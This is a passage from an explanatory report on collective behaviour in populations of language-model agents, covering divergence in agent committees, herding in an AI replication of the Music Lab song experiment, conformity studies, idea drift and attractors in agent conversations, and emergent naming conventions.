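The committees match this definition only loosely. Because each agent's preferences add up to one, two runs can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. At the highest rate in the table, a gap of 0.1 would reach that limit in 28 rounds, so exponential growth can be seen only while the gap is small. The limit doesn't rule out chaos, since chaotic systems are bounded too.

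Text is a bigger problem because different prompts differ by at least one token, so they can't start arbitrarily close together. Jaca and colleagues get around this by slightly changing the numbers that represent the prompt inside a single model. They find that runs separate in sudden jumps while staying within bounds, which they consider a signature of chaos. However, in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that changes below a certain size disappear completely in rounding, whereas a strictly chaotic system would amplify even the smallest change. Slightly larger changes can trigger big jumps, and above that range the real difference between the inputs dominates.

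The runs are also too short to show that the growth is exponential. Any widening gap gives a positive slope. If two committees started with identical preferences and then drifted at random, with nothing amplifying their differences, the gap between them would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. Fitting a line to its logarithm from round 3 to round 20 would give $\lambda \approx 0.051$, almost the same as the rates for the two committees with roles. A gap that widened by the same amount every round would give 0.102, which is higher than any rate in the table. Random drift is a realistic explanation for these reruns because every call to a commercial server can add new noise.

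The test with reworded questions adds no new noise, but the software gives every agent the question again in every round. The changed wording therefore affects the committee 20 times, and this steady influence could widen the gap without any amplification.

Shimao and colleagues say that their use of "chaotic" is empirical and that $\lambda$ is best read as an index of instability. Read that way, their results support the more modest conclusion that differences that shouldn't matter can change the course of a discussion, that the gap tends to widen over 20 rounds, and that the committee's design affects how much it widens.

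### Changing a single token

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai came closer to isolating one small change in a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), which makes no claim of chaos. They first replayed a five-agent committee exactly, then briefly disturbed the model's internal state while it was choosing one token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the top token had a clear lead.

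The researchers let the committee continue to the end after 15 of the changes at near-ties. The later text differed in all 15 cases, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. These three cases show that a changed token can change a decision, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected the 15 cases.

### Does interaction make small changes bigger?

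Neither committee study compares a group with a single agent. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, where agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperate-or-cheat game described earlier. The researchers gave agents the same strategic persona in either a plain or a descriptive format. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the cooperation rate was 98.2% with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one.

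When GPT-5.2 played four simple programmed opponents, the same change of format moved its cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. Playing another agent also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek, so interaction between agents doesn't always amplify a small change.

Some of the increase may come from the experiment's design. When two agents played each other, both had the changed persona, but a programmed opponent had no persona. Two of the four programmed opponents also made the same move every round, so they couldn't retaliate or return a favour. Giving only one of the two agents the changed persona would separate the effect of interaction from the effect of changing both players.

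Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents for 15 rounds, with personas written either as bullet points or as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, in 99.7% of matched cases, but directed it at the same target in only 55.1%. With prose personas, they interacted more often with agents who held different opinions, and the network became less divided by opinion. Counting only replies and reposts would have missed this change. For Claude and DeepSeek agents, the change in how divided the network was could have been due to chance.

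### Different words, same outcome

A change in wording alters a decision only if it moves the group's preferences across the boundary between two options. Suppose a committee picks the option with the highest average preference. If one run ends with preferences of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18 and another with 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18, they are 0.028 apart but reach different decisions. Two runs that end with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 are five times as far apart but reach the same decision. A forecaster would therefore want to know both how close the vote is and how fast the runs diverge.

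Averages can also be stable when individual results aren't. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, about 37% of tasks would have a mix of successes and failures over five attempts. Yet the overall success rate, 34.4% on average, varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. This is about what one would expect if luck on one task had nothing to do with luck on another, because with 500 independent tasks the standard deviation would be at most

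$$\sqrt{\frac{0.344 \times 0.656}{500}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

Agents on a social platform don't decide independently. If a visible vote count pushes many of them in the same direction, their differences won't average out.

In some groups, an early disturbance fades. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates cars driven by language models and compares runs in which one car starts at a slightly different speed with runs in which it doesn't. The speeds differed at first, but later varied by almost the same amount in both conditions, with standard deviations of 1.98 and 1.99 metres per second. The individual cars may still have followed different paths.

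An interruption can also change a conversation only temporarily. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes agents whose 200-round conversations became repetitive. When the researchers periodically inserted unrelated passages into the agents' prompts, the conversations changed for a while and then returned to familiar content. This suggests an attractor, a state or theme towards which repeated interaction tends from many starting points. But the researchers did only three such runs, and they didn't write the passages directly into the agents' memory. A post that an agent saves to its notes could have a longer effect.

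## Why can early choices decide what becomes popular among agents?

An agent that can see what others have chosen may pick the most popular option because it is popular, which makes that option look even more popular to the next agent. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and it can turn a few accidental early choices into a lasting ranking. A cascade is a series of choices in which each agent is influenced by the earlier choices it can see.

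### An urn with two colours

Mathematicians study cumulative advantage with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the value it settles at is random.

The first two draws show why. The chance that both are red is $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$. The chance that both are blue is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. The same pattern continues, so that after $n$ draws every possible number of red balls is equally likely:

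$$P(R_n = k) = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, n+1$$

In the long run, the share of red can therefore settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. One urn might end up 12% red and another 81% red, although both started the same.

Early draws matter most because the urn still holds few balls. A red ball on the first draw raises the share of red from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the share only to 50.05%. Red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority if the first draw is red, and a 94% chance if the first three are.

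Small changes to the rule can remove this dependence on early luck. Pemantle shows that if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red always returns to one half, however slowly. But if the chance of drawing a colour grows much faster than the number of its balls, for example with the square of that number, eventually only one colour is drawn, according to *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014).

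Real options also differ in quality, which the two colours don't. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, consider people choosing one after another between two options, A and B, where A is the less appealing. Let $x$ be the share of earlier choosers who picked A, and $f(x)$ the chance that the next one does. Under mild assumptions, A can keep a lasting majority only if

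$$f(x) > x \quad \text{for some } x > 0.5$$

In other words, a majority for A has to produce an even larger majority among those who come next. Van de Rijt (2019) gives an example in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose A. This majority is much smaller than 95%, so A's lead shrinks and B eventually overtakes it.

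Even a tiny lead can last if people care mainly about which option is ahead. Suppose 45% choose A and 55% choose B when the two are equally popular, a gap in appeal of 10 percentage points. If moving from just behind to just ahead raises A's chance of being chosen by 20 points, from 35% to 55%, A can keep its lead despite being less appealing. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that such lock-in is always possible when the jump is larger than the gap in appeal. In three experiments with people, this condition correctly predicted most cases.

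### Music Lab

The best-known experiment on cumulative advantage is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), usually called the Music Lab study. Between October 2004 and March 2005, the researchers used a website to offer 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to as many songs as they liked and download the ones they wanted.

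A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads provide a baseline for what people choose when they can't see one another's choices. The software assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Each world started with no downloads, and visitors saw only their own world's download counts. The researchers could compare eight histories that began the same way, which nobody can do with a real music chart.

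Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, success was more unequal and less predictable in the eight worlds than in the independent group, and both effects were stronger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

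The difference between the two versions can't be attributed to ranking alone, because the layout also changed and the second version recruited visitors from other parts of the same teen website. As a result, 74% of its visitors were female, compared with 36% in the first. Later experiments separated ranking from the display of counts. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites one by Abeliuk and colleagues in which ranking contributed more to unpredictability than the counts did. It also cites a laboratory version that found no evidence of social influence.

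### The same experiment with 13 language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab for language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used a music generator to create 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres, but it had no memory or tools, so it was much simpler than the agents on Moltbook.

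Each agent saw all 48 song titles and chose four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

The researchers created 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
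| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by count, with counts |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents in any one world all ran on the same model.

The basic measure is market share. If song $i$ receives $r_i$ of the $R$ recommendations made in world $w$, its share is

$$p_w(i) = \frac{r_i}{R}$$

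Hashemi and colleagues then measured how far each world had moved from the independent baseline, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_w = \sum_i p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

Before calculating the divergence, they added half a recommendation to every song's count, because the formula fails if a song has a share of zero in the baseline. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows faster than the shares move. Suppose there are two songs, each with half of the independent recommendations. A world that splits 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.02, and a world that splits 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37. The shares in the second world have moved four times as far from the baseline, but the divergence is about 18 times as large.

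Unpredictability, $U$, measures how much the worlds differ from one another. For each song, take the difference in its market share between two worlds, and average this over all pairs of worlds. Then average over the $K$ songs. With $W$ worlds,

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \binom{W}{2}^{-1} \sum_{j<k} \left| p_j(i) - p_k(i) \right|$$

Suppose two songs compete in three worlds, and the first song's shares are 70%, 60% and 20%. The differences between pairs of worlds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.33. The second song gets the remaining share in each world, so its average difference is also 0.33, and $U$ is 0.33. If the first song had received 60% in every world, $U$ would be zero.

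Popularity can diverge from the baseline without becoming unpredictable. If seeing the counts made every world favour the same song, all the worlds could move far from the baseline while $U$ stayed at zero. A high $U$ means that different songs won in different reruns.

### How far the worlds moved apart

Showing the counts changed the outcome for all 13 models. The average divergence from independent choices was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in shares, so nine times the divergence means the shares moved about three times as far.

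The ratio falls from nine to four because ranking changed people's choices even more than it changed the agents'. Sorting the list raised average divergence among the agents by about 65%, so human divergence must have more than tripled for the ratio to fall that much.

Across all 13 models, $U$ averaged 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.0028 in the independent condition, where no counts were visible. These numbers look small because the average song has a share of only 2%. Making two worlds of the same model match would require moving about 57% of one world's recommendations to other songs under strong influence, and about 7% in the independent condition.

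Most of the contrast with people comes from the weaker models. The eight models that don't reason step by step before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The reasoning models were only modestly less predictable than people on average, and under strong influence three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable.

The agents' tendency to herd doesn't seem to depend on a high temperature. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight non-reasoning models, $U$ under strong influence rose slightly, from 0.0292 to 0.0306. This may be because agents follow the leader more consistently at a lower temperature.

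Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four made outcomes more stable, reducing the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 and $U$ from 0.0239 to 0.0201. But visible counts still had a large effect. The unpredictability of independent choices fell proportionally more, so unpredictability with visible counts rose from 8.6 to 13.0 times the independent level.

### Do early leads last?

Hashemi and colleagues compared the market shares among the first 30 agents in each world with those among the remaining 690. They also compared each world's final shares with the independent baseline. The table gives the correlations for people and some of the models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of shares rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

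| Population | Baseline, weak | Baseline, strong | First 30, weak | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.349 | 0.149 | 0.925 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| Average, reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
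| Average, other models | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |

Early choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence, and in all 13 under strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with a sorted list, where the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly and the songs' appeal hardly mattered.

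The human correlation of 0.316 probably understates how much early choices influenced people. Participants in the first Music Lab experiment downloaded only about 1.2 songs each, so the first 30 people in a world made around 35 downloads, less than one per song. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations. A smaller sample gives a noisier measure of early popularity, which lowers the correlation even if later people follow the early ones closely.

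Evidence on whether early accidents get corrected is more direct. Van de Rijt split each Music Lab world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half's ranking was closer to the independent one. In the remaining world, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all the others.

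Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average rank correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the first experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the second. Van de Rijt estimated that random samples of independent downloads would have reached correlations of about 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half, so the correction was nearly complete in the first experiment but not in the second.

People also recovered from false information. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the popularity counts partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then did better or worse in line with their false counts. But van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs where the reversal had put the worse song ahead, the better song gained ground afterwards.

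Agents didn't reliably correct themselves. Later recommendations were closer to the independent ranking in some worlds and further from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. GPT-5's worlds stayed fairly close to its independent choices throughout, so there was less to correct, while Gemma 3 4B's worlds stayed far from the choices it made independently.

The experiment by Hashemi and colleagues also doesn't prove that the rankings were permanent. They stopped each world after 720 agents and acknowledge that correction might take longer. To tell whether a ranking is permanent or just slow to correct, they would need to estimate how likely an agent is to choose a song at each level of popularity, as Gelastopoulos and colleagues did for people.

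### Do more capable models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. Under strong influence, models with higher scores usually stayed closer to their independent choices (the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85). Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations between score and unpredictability relative to the independent level were −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

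With only 13 models, it is hard to say what causes this. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of general ability. The models also differ in size and training.

Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that models conform more when they cannot check the answer themselves. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) took questions that each of 23 models had answered correctly alone, then told the model that four peers agreed on the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 22.8% of the time on general multiple-choice questions, 54.8% on difficult science questions, and 71.0% on questions that required recalling an isolated fact. Models that were more accurate on the general multiple-choice questions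 conformed less, but size made no clear difference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also links conformity to ability, finding that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks.

These results make it surprising that reasoning models herded less over songs, since a song recommendation has no correct answer to work out. They may have made better use of the persona's favourite genres or given less weight to the counts, but the experiment doesn't show which. Hashemi and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, DeepSeek-R1, and popularity came up in it in every case.

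High conformity doesn't necessarily produce lock-in either. In Hussain and Nielbo's test of factual recall, models gave the group's wrong answer 71.0% of the time when the group was unanimous, and 54.9% of the time when one member was correct. In both cases, the wrong answer had less support among the new answers than in the group the model saw, so by van de Rijt's criterion, the error would shrink if the new answers became the next group. This applies only to the average over questions that the models could answer correctly alone, and some models conformed far more.

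Capability may also help less once agents start talking to each other. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy and gave 16 of them private objections to it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors did not oppose it publicly, and the rate was unrelated to the model's capability. GPT-4o mini conformed least, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the steadier models in the song experiment, had a rate of 89.5%.

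The main prompts in that study told objectors that they wanted to fit in, and the scoring counted neutral statements as conformity. Conformity still ranged from 52% to 92% after YS removed the instruction to fit in and the suggestion that everyone else agreed. But the prompts also gave the agents their private beliefs, so the study measures whether agents express an assigned opinion more than it measures whether they abandon their own judgement.

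### How far the comparison with people goes

Hashemi and colleagues had no matched group of people, so they compared their agents with data collected from people more than 20 years earlier in a different task. In that task, people heard the songs and could sample as many as they wished. The agents read lyrics instead, and had to pick exactly four songs from a list of titles. They had little other information when they picked, so following the counts may have been sensible.

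People and agents also made different kinds of choices. Someone who downloads a song mainly has to like it, but an agent deciding what to recommend to others has good reason to consider what others have liked. Some of the extra herding might disappear if people and agents did exactly the same task.

In the independent condition, most models chose about equally from all positions in the list, while people strongly favoured the top. People's apparent herding in the sorted list may therefore come partly from a reluctance to scroll down. If so, the experiment understates how much more readily agents follow the counts than people do.

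A broader objection is that models may recognise a famous experiment and act accordingly. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier study that told agents how many others had chosen each answer. When agents instead had to work out the others' opinions from conversation, the herding shrank and in some set-ups vanished. This is a good reason not to treat such experiments as models of human psychology, but it matters less for a social platform, where agents often see explicit counts.

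The differences between models are better supported than the comparison with people, because all 13 models did the same task with the same songs. It is less clear what would happen in a mixed population. Agents with different tastes might break up a cascade, or a few easily influenced agents might start one that others follow. Conversation could spread reasons to disagree as well as pressure to conform.

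### What this implies for a feed ranked by votes

A feed that sorts posts by votes resembles the strong-influence condition. An early vote lifts a post, more agents see it, and some of them vote for it. Sorting also turns a small lead into a visible difference in position, which could have the same effect as the jump that Gelastopoulos and colleagues describe. If two posts are about equally good, one vote may decide which post thousands of agents read. This is an inference, because nobody has run parallel copies of a live agent platform.

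The closest test is *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a feed like that of the Chinese network Weibo. In the simulation, 558 agents read, liked and reposted messages, and the counts changed in response. The agents responded to popularity, but how much depended on the number of posts they saw and what the prompt described as normal behaviour. The researchers did not assign the counts at random, so a popular post might have attracted more likes because it was better. They also used only one small model, and their feed selected posts by freshness and topic rather than by votes.

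Moltbook differs from the song experiment in ways that could weaken the effect. Votes are scarce there, so many posts have no lead to build on. Posts also age, whereas the 48 songs stayed on the list throughout. Under the "Hot" formula from the simulated network described earlier, a post would need about 178 times as many net likes to tie with one published half an hour later. Early votes would decide what is popular for the next few minutes, but not the next month. A "Top" feed without a penalty for age would preserve early leads much longer.

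But an idea can outlast the post that introduced it. Agents may save it in their notes or repeat it in new posts, so an early advantage could last longer than any one ranking. The song experiment can't test this because its agents had no memory and could not create new songs. The concentration of attention on Moltbook isn't conclusive evidence either, because there is only one history to observe and a few good posts might have won in any rerun.

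Platforms can influence how much early luck matters. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that unpredictability depends on how a market uses social influence, and recommends ranking products by quality rather than popularity. An agent platform could estimate quality by showing each new post to a random group of agents with the votes hidden. The low $U$ in the independent worlds shows that agents' combined preferences are quite stable when they choose independently. But if the agents all run on the same model, they may agree because they share a bias, and the ranking would then be predictable but would not reflect quality.

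Forecasting is easier when researchers know every link between agents and have measured how the agents respond to what they see, as in the closed networks of *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026). On an open platform, a forecaster may have only the first few votes. In the song experiment, the first few votes were often enough to predict which songs would stay popular, but nobody could have predicted this before voting began.

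## What happens to ideas as agents pass them on and combine them?

In the song experiment, agents chose songs from a fixed list and could not change them. Agents on a social platform can rewrite what they read, so an idea may change as it spreads. Suppose an agent posts a method for controlling an Android phone and warns that it works only on recent models. A second agent that reposts the instructions word for word is copying. If a third agent leaves out the warning and a fourth recommends the method for any phone, the idea has drifted. If agents that started out writing about phones, poetry and tax all end up writing about what it is like to be an agent, their posts have converged. An agent that combines the phone method with somebody else's prayer timetable to make an alarm has recombined two ideas.

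Convergence reduces the variety of ideas in circulation, and recombination increases it. Drift can do either, depending on whether agents tend to change ideas in the same direction.

### One sentence rewritten fifty times

The simplest way to study such changes is to have a model rewrite its own output repeatedly. Tacheny (2025) did this in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, starting with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent and keep its meaning exactly. In the other, it was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Both loops ran for 50 steps on a small DeepSeek model.

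Tacheny used embeddings to score how similar the sentences were, with 1 indicating the same meaning. In the paraphrase loop, consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny concludes that the paraphrase loop settles around an attractor, while the negation loop wanders without one.

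The sentences complicate both conclusions, because the paraphrases settled without keeping the original meaning. From step 24 onwards, every sentence mentions emotion, which the original did not. No single step changed much, so an agent comparing each version only with the previous one might not have noticed the drift.

The negation loop moved away from the subject of music within three steps, but from step 20 to step 50 its sentences alternated between describing reality as subjective, fluid or chaotic at every even step and as objective, fixed or orderly at every odd one. Tacheny's test could not detect this pattern because it detects only runs of consecutive sentences with a similarity of at least 0.8, and the prompt made each sentence contradict the last. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier would have been a better test.

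Tacheny reports one run of each loop, all from the same starting sentence. The runs show that instructions matter a great deal, but they don't show whether other starting sentences would have led to the same results.

### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of AI agents for 50 steps. Each agent received only the previous agent's text and was told to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, depending on the chain's task. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of text, task and model, or 1,800 in all, using six models from 2024 or earlier.

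They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps, $y_{50}$, from its value in the original text, $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

If another 50 steps have the same effect, and so on, then after $k$ rounds of 50 steps

$$y_{50k} = l + s^k (y_0 - l), \qquad l = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

When $s$ is between −1 and 1, the values approach the attractor's position, $l$. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as $1-s$. For example, if positivity runs from −1 to 1, and $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, the attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after 100, while a cheerful one that starts at 1 falls to 0.7 and then to 0.58.

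Toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a level close to zero. Attraction was weakest when agents rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. A further experiment varied only how much freedom the instructions gave, and confirmed that more freedom meant stronger attraction. Agents on a social platform usually have a lot of freedom, so their posts may be closer to taking inspiration from a text or continuing it than to rephrasing it.

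A single step was often a poor guide to the rest of the chain. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

However, a high "strength" only means that the end of a chain depends little on its beginning. If chains ended with a random tone unrelated to the original, $s$ would be zero and the strength would be 1, even though the final texts had little in common. The two Llama 3 models show a milder version of this problem, because their chains split into two groups, one more positive than the other, and a single attractor position can't describe both. The four measures also mostly capture style, so two texts with the same scores might have no ideas in common.

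### What models talk about when nobody gives them a subject

In May 2025, Anthropic described a case of convergence in its system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or messages representing silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analysed, about 96 times in each on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

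Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander compares it to an image model that repeatedly copies its own pictures until a slight bias becomes a caricature. If each reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be more than four times as effusive as the opening message. This would explain why the conversations escalated, but not why Claude leaned towards spirituality in the first place. It also fits Anthropic's finding that when the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase.

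The attractor varies between models, even those from the same company. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests on seven Claude models. The most common main topic was consciousness for Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (50%). A forecast based on Opus 4 would therefore have been wrong about these two later models.

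Other companies' models can reach the spiritual attractor too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

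These conversations also changed how the models answered later questions. With a finished conversation in its context, a model was more likely to say that nature is conscious and less likely to favour mechanistic explanations. The open-ended prompt caused part of this shift, but the full conversation changed more answers than the prompt alone. An agent could therefore carry a theme from one discussion into an unrelated one, at least while the first remains in its context.

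### Different models in one conversation

Copies of the same model share all their habits, so they can reinforce each other's. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested whether different models would still converge. Pairs drawn from seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and Ko and Geiping compared the embeddings of their final messages. When models debated copies of themselves, they started from similar positions, but each model ended up in its own characteristic region of the embedding space.

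For a mixed pair, let $d_{\text{mixed}}$ be the distance between the two models' final messages, and let $d_{\text{self}}$ be the distance between their final messages when each debates a copy of itself. The contraction is

$$C = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{mixed}}}{d_{\text{self}}}$$

On average across 17 pairs, the models moved 23.6% closer to each other but remained far from identical. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano moved 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved 1.3% further apart.

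Even this average may overstate how much the models influenced each other's habits. The final messages in a mixed debate come from the same conversation and probably address the same points, whereas those used for comparison come from two separate conversations. Some of the contraction could therefore reflect a shared subject.

Some models also had more influence than others. On average, Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1 nano. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do. In a mixed population, the model that resists change the most may therefore matter more than the most common one.

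Models also moved in directions other than towards their partners. This may mean that interaction produces something new, but some of the movement is probably ordinary variation, since two runs of the same debate wouldn't end with identical messages.

### How a group agrees on a name

Agents can also converge because they are rewarded for agreeing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied this with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form.

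Groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, the software picked two at random, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each then saw the other's choice, and agents remembered their last five interactions. The prompt mentioned only one other player, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement across a group.

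At first, matches were rare. But agents tended to repeat a name that had just worked and to switch after a failure, so a name with a small lead produced more matches and spread further. With three of the four models, the whole group used one name by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Luck alone didn't determine which name won. In a version with only two names, Q and M, single agents with no memory chose each about half the time. Yet M won in all 40 groups running Llama 3 70B, all 40 running Llama 3.1 70B, and 36 of 40 running Llama 2 70B. It also won in 26 of 40 groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that is weak evidence of bias, because 40 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

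Llama 3.1's choices show where the bias came from. Take any history $h$ of earlier choices, and let $\bar h$ be the same history with Q and M swapped. An agent that treats the two names alike must satisfy

$$P(M \mid h) = P(Q \mid \bar h)$$

After playing M and seeing Q, then playing Q and seeing M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the likely histories, their preference for M was 50.8% in the first interaction, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third, and later interactions reinforced M's lead.

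Ashery and colleagues describe this as a group bias that individual agents lack, which is true only of agents with empty memories. They found the asymmetry by giving a single agent different histories, so the bias was already present in how each agent responded to experience. Testing an agent only at the start, before it has any memories, would miss it.

Some critics argued that the models might only be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that this explanation overlooks the group biases and tipping points. They had also repeated the game with random six-character strings as names, and groups again favoured one of the two. Training might explain why agents repeat a successful name, but it is unlikely to explain why groups favour one random string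 over another.

### When a minority can change the convention

Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable an agreed name was. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name and added committed agents that always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to change the whole group's choice, and what share of the group they made up.

| Model | Group size | To replace the weaker name, Q | To replace the stronger name, M |
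|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the name Q without any committed agents, while in Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group to replace the name M. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The tipping point for language models clearly varies, even within the same group, depending on which name is being replaced.

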